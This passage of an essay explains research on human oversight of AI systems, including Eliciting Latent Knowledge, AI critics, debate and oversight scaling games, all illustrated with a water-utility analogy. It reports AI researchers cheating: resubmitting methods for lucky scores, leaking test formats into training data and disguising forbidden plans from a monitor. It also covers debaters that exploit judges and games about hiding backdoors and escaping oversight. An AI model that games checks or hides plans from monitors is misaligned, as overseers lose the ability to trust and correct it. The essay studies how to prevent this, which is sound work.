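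She can make some of this checkable. The utility could dig up a few old pipes, run the new water through them and measure the lead. But that takes a year, and it tests only for the harm somebody suspected.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute divide tasks similarly. A *crisp* task has clear criteria, and experts agree on the right answer. A *fuzzy* task lacks such criteria, but people may still judge it well, as when they decide whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically wrong. The researchers note that scientists have often made such errors. Physicists in the 19th century widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Such correction works when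 people can survive being wrong for a while. The city could recover more easily from a few badly planned nights than from 18 months of lead exposure.

### The guarded vault

A reviewer may lack information that the AI system has. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explored this problem in the report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, using the example of an imaginary vault that protects a diamond.

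The vault has so many locks, doors and traps that only an AI system can operate it. One part of the system, the *predictor*, forecasts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. A planner searches for a sequence whose predicted video looks good. If the diamond is still there at the end of the video, the owner approves.

Many sequences could produce such a video. In some, the doors close and the diamond stays where it is, while in others a thief takes it and puts a picture of a diamond in front of the lens. The owner can't tell these cases apart by watching more carefully, because the videos are the same. More cameras would make the trick harder, but a stronger search might find a way to get past all of them. Like an approval search for water plans, the planner can choose such a trick without intending to deceive anyone.

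The predictor may still represent the fact that the diamond is gone. It might need that fact to predict, for instance, what the camera would show if somebody knocked the picture over. This is the *latent knowledge* of the title, and the owner would like to access it by asking, "Is the diamond still there?"

An obvious approach is to train another component, the *reporter*, to answer such questions from the predictor's internal state. The owner trains it on cases where people know the right answer. But two kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases:

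- One translates what the predictor represents about the vault.
- The other works out what a person watching the video would believe, and says that.

A reporter is a model trained to answer questions about what an AI system predicts a plan will do. One kind of reporter gives the system's actual prediction, and another gives the answer a person reviewing the plan would believe. Their answers differ only when the person would be fooled, and in those cases nobody can supply the correct answer for training. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many ways to favour the first kind of reporter and described how each might fail.

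The system in the brown-water example had no such knowledge to extract, because nothing in it represented sediment. In the new river case, a system trained on decades of water-quality records might internally predict the lead but still select the plan, because its score counts only costs and the engineer's approval. The utility would then need a reporter that reveals the lead to her rather than one that repeats what she already believes.

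#### Leike's answer

Leike gave a medical example of the problem. An AI system might predict in detail how a drug affects the body but be unable to explain its prediction. People would have to run trials to check it, and the trials might miss side effects that develop slowly.

He answered that reviewers should reject work that comes without adequate evidence, even if the system's hunch happens to be right. They will lose some good drugs or have to use slower programs as a result. He thought that even large losses might be acceptable for alignment research, since the research system wouldn't be competing directly with less careful products.

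He also doubted that the problem was serious in the models of 2022. OpenAI had compared how well a model could detect flaws in its own answers with how many it pointed out when asked. The gap was surprisingly small, though it worried him that the gap didn't shrink in larger models. This result is mildly reassuring about flaws that people can confirm, but it is weaker evidence about cases like the vault, where no one can confirm them.

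### The case against relying on review

Christiano had described the drawback of Leike's rule in a 2018 interview. Suppose an AI system recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up many things the AI could do for them. He thought competition makes refusal difficult, because those who go slowly end up with a smaller share of the world's resources.

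If the old river still supplies enough water, the engineer can refuse the new one, because refusing loses the city only £2 million a year. If the old river is drying up, she may have to choose between approving a plan she can't judge and accepting a shortage she expects. Leike's rule is therefore sound advice when the reviewer can refuse a plan without serious harm. Limiting the system to plans its reviewer understands also brings back the lesser-ability limit on Christiano's Arthur.

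#### Plans too large to read

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked what could justify launching a very powerful AI system to end the danger from AI as a whole. He thought approaches that relied heavily on reviewing the system's output were doomed.

One of his reasons was that people could not check what such a plan would do, particularly if it included new molecular technology. His other reason was that a real plan branches, with later steps that depend on the results of earlier ones. A system might propose to build a laboratory, run experiments, think about the results and then decide what to build. The later steps don't exist yet when the reviewer reads the plan, so if she approves it, she is trusting the system's future reasoning as well as the steps she has read.

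A less dramatic plan can also leave most of its decisions for later, such as a ten-year proposal to replace the city's mains "as surveys show the need." The utility can require new approval at each branch, which works if the engineer can judge each decision when it arises and the delay is tolerable. Soares would presumably answer that she couldn't judge the branches either for the plans he had in mind. His argument is strong for plans of that size, but it isn't a reason to stop reviewing plans as small as tomorrow's pump schedule.

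#### A client who doesn't know what to ask

The alignment researcher John Wentworth compared people who want AI to solve alignment to the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert to draw seven mutually perpendicular lines on a flat surface. The client doesn't know enough to ask for something possible. He also can't reliably tell an expert from a confident fraud, and he may not notice if he gets the wrong thing. Wentworth thought the last problem was especially serious, because people can't improve by trial and error if they don't notice their errors.

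He accepted that better displays would help. He told a story about an aircraft whose pilots kept pulling up the wheels on landing because the wheel lever was identical to the flap lever beside it. Putting a small rubber wheel on the lever solved the problem. But a display's designer has to know which mistakes to prevent, and nobody will add flow direction to the engineer's charts until someone realises that it matters.

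Wentworth concluded that people who hope to delegate alignment research should learn as much of the subject as they can. Even partial knowledge helps a client catch more mistakes. This agrees with the results for advanced programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' planted-fault test.

Some of his critics replied that people without expertise work productively with experts all the time. They do, but patients and house buyers also rely on licences, reputations and courts, which filter out many of the worst experts before anyone has to judge them. Another critic thought that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. He concluded that a cautious organisation could get some value from AI proposals if it moved one step at a time, but doubted that a reckless one would.

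### How much better must checking be?

Leike also argued, against the pessimists, that if nobody can recognise a good solution to alignment, a human who finds one won't be able to convince anyone else to use it. This problem would hinder purely human research too.

In an online discussion of this argument, one contributor answered that human proposals may contain honest mistakes, but are unlikely to have been selected for looking sound when they aren't. Another thought that the usual problem is the opposite of the one Leike described, because people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws. In cryptography, he guessed, designing a widely trusted cipher took perhaps a tenth of the effort that went into learning to recognise a good one. His opponent replied that recognising a good cipher, or an attack on one, is still easier than inventing it. They were partly counting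 different things. Checking one more cipher may take little effort today because people have already spent decades learning what to check for.

The same discussion included a calculation about all possible documents of 10,000 binary digits. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ of them are alignment proposals that look promising to a reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct. A system that picked a promising document at random would then have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being right. A critic objected that the same calculation would imply that human researchers' promising proposals are almost never correct. The chance that a proposal is correct depends on how its author arrived at it, and honest researchers don't pick promising documents at random.

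The objection seems right. It is close to Ryan Carey's point that proposals from Christiano's Arthur become riskier as the search moves further from what people would ordinarily think of.

Leike distinguished two versions of his claim. The strong version, which he thought unlikely to be true, is that people without assistance never approve a bad proposal. The weaker version is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them with the same assistance. He added that a reviewer must avoid approving bad proposals, but that rejecting many good ones is acceptable because the system can always generate more.

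That standard is hard to meet when good proposals are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 proposals are sound. A reviewer who approves half of the sound ones and rejects 99% of the others will approve 50 sound proposals and 99 unsound ones, so about two thirds of her approvals will be wrong.

#### Starting with research that people can measure

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, analysed the dispute in a 2025 essay on whether people can safely automate alignment research. He divided the research by how people would evaluate it. Some of it aims to raise a score on an agreed measure, and some is ordinary experimental science. The rest is conceptual, such as arguments about how a future system would behave in situations that nobody can safely test. He expected conceptual work to be the hardest to evaluate. He hoped that AI systems could first do experimental work, which people can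 already judge fairly well, and that the results would help people oversee the conceptual work. He treated deliberate sabotage by the AI as a separate problem.

Leike, by then at Anthropic, reached a similar position. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reports that his team focused its research for much of 2025 on overseeing AI systems on hard fuzzy tasks, but made little progress on them. He counts automated alignment research among these tasks, but thinks researchers can get around the problem by making more of that research measurable. For example, one AI system can try to provoke bad behaviour in another while a third scores the result. He also expects people to understand the work of an AI researcher of roughly human ability, since alignment research is their own field.

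Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the measurable part can be separated so neatly. A researcher who tests a model for dangerous behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to design the test and what the result means. Somebody then has to judge from many results whether the next model is safe to use.

That last step can fail even if every individual result is reported correctly. Suppose ten experiments each have a 10% chance of making an unsafe model look safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. But if there is a 5% chance that they share a false assumption that would make them all mislead, the chance is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated research to share more errors than human research, because copies of one model share their training. A reader of Leike's post made the same objection, adding that all research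 involves many small judgements, so people can't realistically double-check every one.

### AI-proposed research with a score

Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested these positions with the same AI model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the first, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose problems whose results they could measure. Two of the three researchers work with Anthropic, which makes the model.

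The study covered ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and making things up. For each one, five AI researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each researcher read earlier work, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes, received a score, and then tried again.

The score was based on several public tests of the behaviour. For each test, it measured how much of the distance between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed:

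(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The researchers combined the k test scores with a *geometric mean*, which multiplies them together and takes the kth root. A method that closed half the distance on two tests and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 33%, so an AI researcher couldn't do well by improving on only some of the tests. A separate check disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

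For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a test that the AI researchers had never seen. The methods selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced bad behaviour in almost all of a set of simulated conversations that nobody had used to select them. When the AI researchers optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

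#### Comparison with human ideas

Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair comparison. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas before submitting them. The AI result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and picking the highest score inflates it, an effect Smith and Winkler call the optimizer's curse. Giving the AI researchers a human idea to start from made no clear difference in 30 further runs.

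#### What was left for people to review

People chose the behaviours, the tests and the rules, and software then did most of the evaluation, so nobody had to judge whether an idea was promising. AI monitors read each program before it ran to check that it obeyed the rules and matched its written description. The AI researchers had to write that description before they saw any results, so they couldn't invent a justification afterwards.

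Chen and colleagues still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 cases, an AI researcher resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, it copied the format of a test into the training data, and in eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. Some attempts fell into more than one group. None of the 39 became a reported method. The true number may be higher, because another AI system searched for the cheating and could have missed some.

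In another trial, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, produced training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65% on the simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

This supports Leike's case for measurable research, but it doesn't show that people can recognise a good alignment method without a reliable test. Chen and colleagues expect trouble with rare failures that nobody has learned to measure. They didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

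### AI-proposed research without a score

Kirgis and colleagues gave the same model research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. The questions had no agreed measure of success. One was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that data has changed since a model was trained. An AI agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each question. The papers' authors then reviewed the agent's results as they would a conference submission.

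The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had handled the engineering, running experiments that used hundreds of hours of computing and fixing most technical problems themselves. Their initial ideas resembled the authors' own, but they abandoned them after small, weak tests and presented the failures as findings. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

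The agents also had a separate copy of the model review their drafts, giving it only the finished paper. In about 15 rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, such as the use of hand-picked examples, but listed them alongside minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. When one outside AI review tool recommended accepting early drafts, both agents gave that verdict too much weight.

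In this study, AI systems were better at criticising research than at producing it, as Leike's principle would predict. Kirgis and colleagues warn against reading too much into this. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

The human verdicts have limits too. The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's organisers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The sample was only two papers, although repeating one experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, led to most of the same problems. The organisers have published the reviews so that other experts can disagree.

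The study shows that experts can reject poor research when its faults are visible. It doesn't test whether they would catch a hidden error in a convincing paper, which is the case that worries Bowkis and colleagues. The agents had not been trained on these reviewers' verdicts, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results to make the papers look better.

The reviews also took a lot of work. The authors had already spent months on the questions, and grading this detailed takes days, so the study covered only two papers. By comparison, Chen and colleagues' AI researchers produced 1,601 methods.

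## Giving the reviewer help with critics, debates and proofs

Expert reviews that take days can't keep up with AI systems that produce hundreds of proposals, so researchers have tried having other AI systems do part of the checking. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let people supervise systems whose work they can't judge unaided. Each method replaces the question "Is this plan acceptable?" with a smaller one. The engineer may only have to confirm one fault, settle one disputed point, judge one part of the plan, or read the statement of a theorem.

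### Critics that point to a flaw

A *critic* is an AI system that looks for faults in a proposal and describes them. Without one, the engineer has to search 60 operations for anything that might go wrong. The critic might report that water in the old iron main will run backwards from 2 to 5 a.m. and could stir up sediment. She can then confirm the flow direction in the network model and ask a colleague about the pipe. But if the critic raises no objection, she can't tell whether the plan is sound or the critic missed something.

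McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained such a critic at OpenAI and called it CriticGPT. The training worked as follows:

1. Contractors put subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review.
2. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule.
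3. They rated several critiques of the altered code.
4. A reward model learned to predict the ratings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to score well.

Because the raters knew where the bug was, they could tell a critique that found it from one that only sounded thorough.

CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code by hand. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. For errors that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time.

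The critic also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems more often than people did. When contractors edited its critiques, the results were more comprehensive than reviews they wrote alone and contained fewer false claims than the critic's unedited critiques. But the edited critiques were no more comprehensive than the unedited ones, so the contractors mostly helped by removing false warnings.

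McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem in an answer, a person who saw its critique found a serious problem 24% of the time. Second raters without critiques marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers as severely. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the critic had already selected suspicious answers and its critiques may have influenced the raters.

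Most of the programs were short, and the researchers did not study faults spread across many lines. The brown-water plan has this kind of fault, because each of its three operations is harmless alone.

### Code review by machine

By late 2025 OpenAI was using an AI reviewer on all its pull requests. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the reviewer can search the whole codebase and run code, whereas earlier tools were mostly given only the changed lines. With this access, it found more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms.

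They chose to let the reviewer miss somewhat more faults in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a tool that wastes their time. A comment is worth showing if the following quantity is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a warning about a pump would save £200 if correct, takes £10 of the engineer's time to check, and does £20 of harm to her trust if false. A warning with a 30% chance of being correct is worth £36 on average, while one with a 5% chance loses £19. If the warning concerns a trunk main and would save £50,000, it is worth about £470 even with a 1% chance of being correct. The critic should therefore use a lower probability threshold for warnings when the stakes are higher.

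Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% for human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on AI-written code.

These figures show that many comments were useful, but they don't give a catch rate because they leave out faults that neither the reviewer nor the developer noticed. The researchers also tested the reviewer on faults that people had already confirmed. It found a larger share of them in human-written code than in Codex's code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less computing time. One possible reason is that the same underlying model writes and reviews the code.

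OpenAI reports fewer bug fixes after merging, but gives no numbers, and warns that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, April 2026) describes an option that lets a separate agent, instead of the user, approve actions that cross the boundary of a coding agent's restricted environment. The option resembles Anthropic's permission classifier.

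#### Faster decisions, uncertain quality

In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (July 2026), Zhong, Noei and colleagues studied the wider effect of AI reviewers using 1.02 million pull requests from 207 open-source projects. The data covers the period from before the projects used AI reviewers until after they had adopted *agents*, which can look up other code and run tools.

The time to a decision per thousand lines of code fell by 2.5 days, from 8.5, in projects that adopted AI gradually, and by 4.5 days, from 10.4, in those that moved quickly to agents. It did not change significantly in projects that had relied heavily on simpler AI reviewers. Dividing by lines of code makes large code changes look quick, and agents tended to review larger ones, so part of the difference may come from the measure.

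Zhong and colleagues judged quality by warning signs in the review process, such as very large changes or missing explanations. At least one sign appeared in 69% to 76% of reviews by people alone and in 78% to 94% of reviews that involved AI. No combination of people and AI was consistently better than people alone on both speed and quality.

Most of the increase came from a single sign, the same reviewer handling at least half of a developer's pull requests. A project that uses one AI reviewer for every pull request will show this sign whether or not more bugs get through. The study did not count the bugs that got through, and projects chose their own tools, so it can't show that AI made reviews worse.

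The human part of the review gives some reason to worry. When an agent started the review or several agents took part, the agents usually summarised the change and a person replied with one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change.

### Debates over one disputed point

In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. The judge doesn't have to examine a whole argument, because each debater has a reason to attack the weakest part of the other's case.

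Suppose one system claims that tonight's water plan is safe and supports this with ten claims, one for each district. Its opponent disputes the claim about the old town. The system supports that claim with ten more about the mains there, and the opponent disputes the one about the iron main. The system then makes ten claims about that pipe, and the opponent disputes the claim that water always flows through it in the same direction. The engineer looks this up and finds it is false. She has checked only one of the 1,000 claims that the full argument would contain at its lowest level.

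This works only if the opponent can find the false claim and the engineer can judge it. An opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong without being able to say which step fails. If it picks a claim to dispute at random at each stage, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching a single false claim at the bottom. Theorists call arguments whose errors are this hard to locate *obfuscated arguments*, and have proposed more complicated forms of debate to deal with them.

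In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had AI debaters argue over questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly, compared with 60% without help, and AI judges answered 76% correctly, compared with 48%. Judges also gave more correct answers when the debaters were optimised to be more persuasive.

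In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. When the debaters had no text hidden from the judge to draw on, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of debate's early success may therefore have come from giving judges information they lacked. An engineer would probably gain more from debaters who can show her pipe records than from those who only reason about the charts she already has.

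#### Human judges in 2026

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on people who began with correct or mistaken beliefs. Its five experiments with people covered 507 judgments about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. In the basic version, each person chose between two claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. For comparison, other participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the claims.

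| Form of help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subject | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a weighted vote by several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains in the basic debate and the weighted vote were statistically significant, but the gain on related questions was not. Debate helped people correct their mistakes, but their 57.6% accuracy in the basic debates was not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Going by the percentages, about 92 people seem to have judged the basic debates, in which case the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 67%.

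Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could be due to chance. When similar judges deliberated as a group, a correct minority gave up its answer more often than a mistaken minority corrected itself, but the pattern reversed in more diverse groups. A utility that wants several judges should therefore choose people with different knowledge, and probably have them vote before they talk.

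### Splitting a plan into parts

*Decomposition* divides a plan into pieces small enough to judge. One engineer could check the pumps, another the tanks and a third the valves. An AI system could also do some of this work. In Christiano's iterated amplification, people divide the task themselves.

Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025), in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, propose letting a more capable AI planner divide a task into parts. An AI system of roughly human ability, trained to follow people's current values, would solve and judge each part. The planner would then assemble the parts, and separate software would check whether the result completed the task. Training would reward the planner for a correct result and for parts that were judged favorably, but nobody would judge whether the whole result was acceptable.

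Their example is an AI agent that books a restaurant for a group. One part asks each person for their preferred restaurants, another finds a restaurant that suits everyone, and a third books a table. Each part works as intended, but if the agent books every restaurant anyone mentions before looking for one that suits everyone, the group ends up with many unwanted reservations.

Three specialists could each approve their part of the brown-water plan for the same reason. Someone has to judge the parts together, and dividing the plan more finely makes this harder.

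Mai and colleagues suggest allowing only simple ways of combining the parts, keeping the parts large enough to contain most of the difficult logic, and having the reviewer judge a summary of the whole. The engineer could then notice the reversed flow, but only if the summary mentions its direction. The proposal is untested, and its central assumption, that good parts will usually produce a good whole, is still a hypothesis.

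### Proofs that a machine can check

A *formal proof* is written in a language precise enough for software, such as the widely used program Lean, to check every step. Once Lean accepts a proof, a reader doesn't have to follow the argument or trust whoever wrote it. She still has to read the statement of the theorem, including its definitions and assumptions, and decide whether this is the claim she needs proved.

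Suppose the water system proves that, for any demand up to 20% above the forecast, tonight's plan keeps the pressure above the legal minimum at every working sensor. This covers more cases than the engineer could simulate. But the statement would also be true of a plan that takes the hilltop sensor offline and lets the pressure there collapse. It should have covered every point in the network. Even then, the proof would apply only to the utility's computer model, which may have the wrong diameter for a pipe and doesn't include sediment.

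A theorem can also be true but useless because its assumptions contradict each other. Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so the software will accept the proof. The engineer should therefore ask for an example of an ordinary night that meets all the assumptions.

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. An expert who took a week to check each manuscript by hand would need about 14 years of uninterrupted work to finish. When a result has a Lean proof, software can check the argument, and experts can focus on whether the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and whether the result is new or interesting.

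The other manuscripts still need ordinary review. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs could contain errors. The collection includes a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Even reading the statement of such a result takes specialist knowledge, because a small mistake in a definition can turn a hard theorem into an easy one.

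Mathematics suits this method unusually well because definitions determine what its objects are. But a proof about a water network is only as reliable as the model's match to the actual pipes, and no proof can establish that match without measurements.

### Can the helper keep pace with the planner?

Critics and debate judges are useful only if they can cope with the systems they oversee. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how this depends on the two systems' abilities. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to oversee a "Houdini" that tries to escape oversight. They rated both sides with the Elo system used in chess, where a Guard that trails by d points has a

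1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

chance of winning. A Guard that trails by 400 points wins about one game in 11.

The researchers measured each model's general ability by its score on a public chatbot leaderboard. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system that scored 400 points higher than its overseer.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
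| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks far safer than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. More encouragingly, better judges were right more often, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the attacker more than the defender because stronger models more often produced a working backdoor, not because their backdoors were harder to notice.

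#### A chain of overseers

The estimates in the table already allow for *nested oversight*, where people use a trusted system to oversee a slightly stronger one, then use that one to oversee the next. Suppose the Guard has a 400-point advantage in the game over an equally capable Houdini, but must oversee a Houdini that is 800 points more capable. If each point of general ability is worth one point in the game, the Guard trails by 400 and succeeds 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points each, every Guard leads by 200 and succeeds 76% of the time. All four must succeed, so the whole chain succeeds about 33% of the time (0.76⁴). Dividing the same gap into five steps would lower this slightly.

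A chain helps here only because the Guard has the advantage when the two sides are equally capable. If Houdini has that advantage instead, Engels and colleagues find that a single step is best. The games are also much simpler than real oversight. The researchers told the models to be deceptive and didn't test how an error at one step might affect the next.

#### Christiano and Alfour

In December 2022 Paul Christiano discussed the same problem with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Christiano described one AI model that acts as both planner and supervisor. The planner proposes actions, and the supervisor answers a person's questions about what those actions would do. The person uses the answers to score the actions, and also scores the answers for accuracy. Both roles draw on the same knowledge and experience.

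Alfour asked what would happen if the person and the supervisor could judge plans only a day ahead, and the planner then learned to plan years ahead. The two might approve a plan whose harm would come later than they could foresee. Christiano asked why the planner would gain this ability and the supervisor would not. Alfour suggested the planner might learn by trying things in the world. For example, it could search the internet for teaching techniques and find that the first nine fail and the tenth works. Christiano replied that the supervisor would see the same results.

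Christiano seems right that a supervisor can have access to a planner's new knowledge. But the supervisor also has to use that knowledge in its answers, and Christiano said his own research focused on cases where it doesn't. One example is a reporter whose answers only repeat what the engineer already believes about the new river.

Alfour also had a broader worry that when an AI system keeps notes, uses tools and works with other systems, it becomes part of a larger system that a supervisor may not understand, even if the supervisor understands the original one. Christiano answered that judging a plan should include judging these effects, but he broadly agreed that training on human feedback would not help with the risk Alfour had in mind.

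Experiments don't show a general advantage for either the planner or the supervisor. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by William Saunders and others that larger models produce work that is harder to criticise, but are also better critics. Engels and colleagues also found both patterns in their games, so a utility would have to measure which effect is stronger for its own kind of plan.

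### How help goes wrong

#### Critics with the same blind spots

A second opinion adds little if it comes from a system that makes the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of several hundred models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, random wrong answers would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them.

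*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. An AI critic may therefore approve a bad plan because it would have made the same mistake.

More copies of one critic will catch faults a single copy missed by chance, but not faults the model never checks for. If no part of the water system represents sediment, ten critics working from the same data will probably all miss the brown water. A critic with access to the pipes' ages and past customer complaints is more likely to catch the problem, even if it is a weaker model.

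#### Critics as a target for training

FAR AI's argument about helpers applies if the utility penalises the planner whenever a critic objects, because training then favours any plan that draws no objection, whether or not the plan is sound. The argument also applies to debate. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which debaters trained against a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. In another experiment they cite, debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback, so debate can help even if it doesn't remove the problem.

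OpenAI uses different checkers for training and for reviewing finished code, mainly because many false alarms are acceptable in training but not in reviews that people read. Separate checkers also make it possible to test whether a model is gaming the one used in training. Suppose the training checker used to object to 30 plans in 100 and now objects to five. If a second checker, never used in training, still objects to 30, the plans have probably become better at satisfying the first checker without becoming safer. This test works less well if both checkers miss the same problems.

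#### Arguments that persuade without informing

Critics and debaters communicate through arguments, and AI systems have become very good at persuading people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Neither result means that the AI's arguments left people better informed.

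Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to ignore bad advice. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. Depending on the group, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. Assistants that argued for the truth had an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their answers. The researchers chose questions that people often get wrong, and the first experiment used only psychology students, so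 an experienced engineer may be better at resisting bad advice in her own field.

But she seldom gets the feedback that made the difference. If she accepts a critic's assurance that a valve operation is harmless, she may not learn for years that it weakened a pipe. The utility could use its planted faults to give her some feedback. It could attach false assurances to some of the faulty plans and false warnings to some of the sound ones, then tell her after each verdict whether the critic was right.
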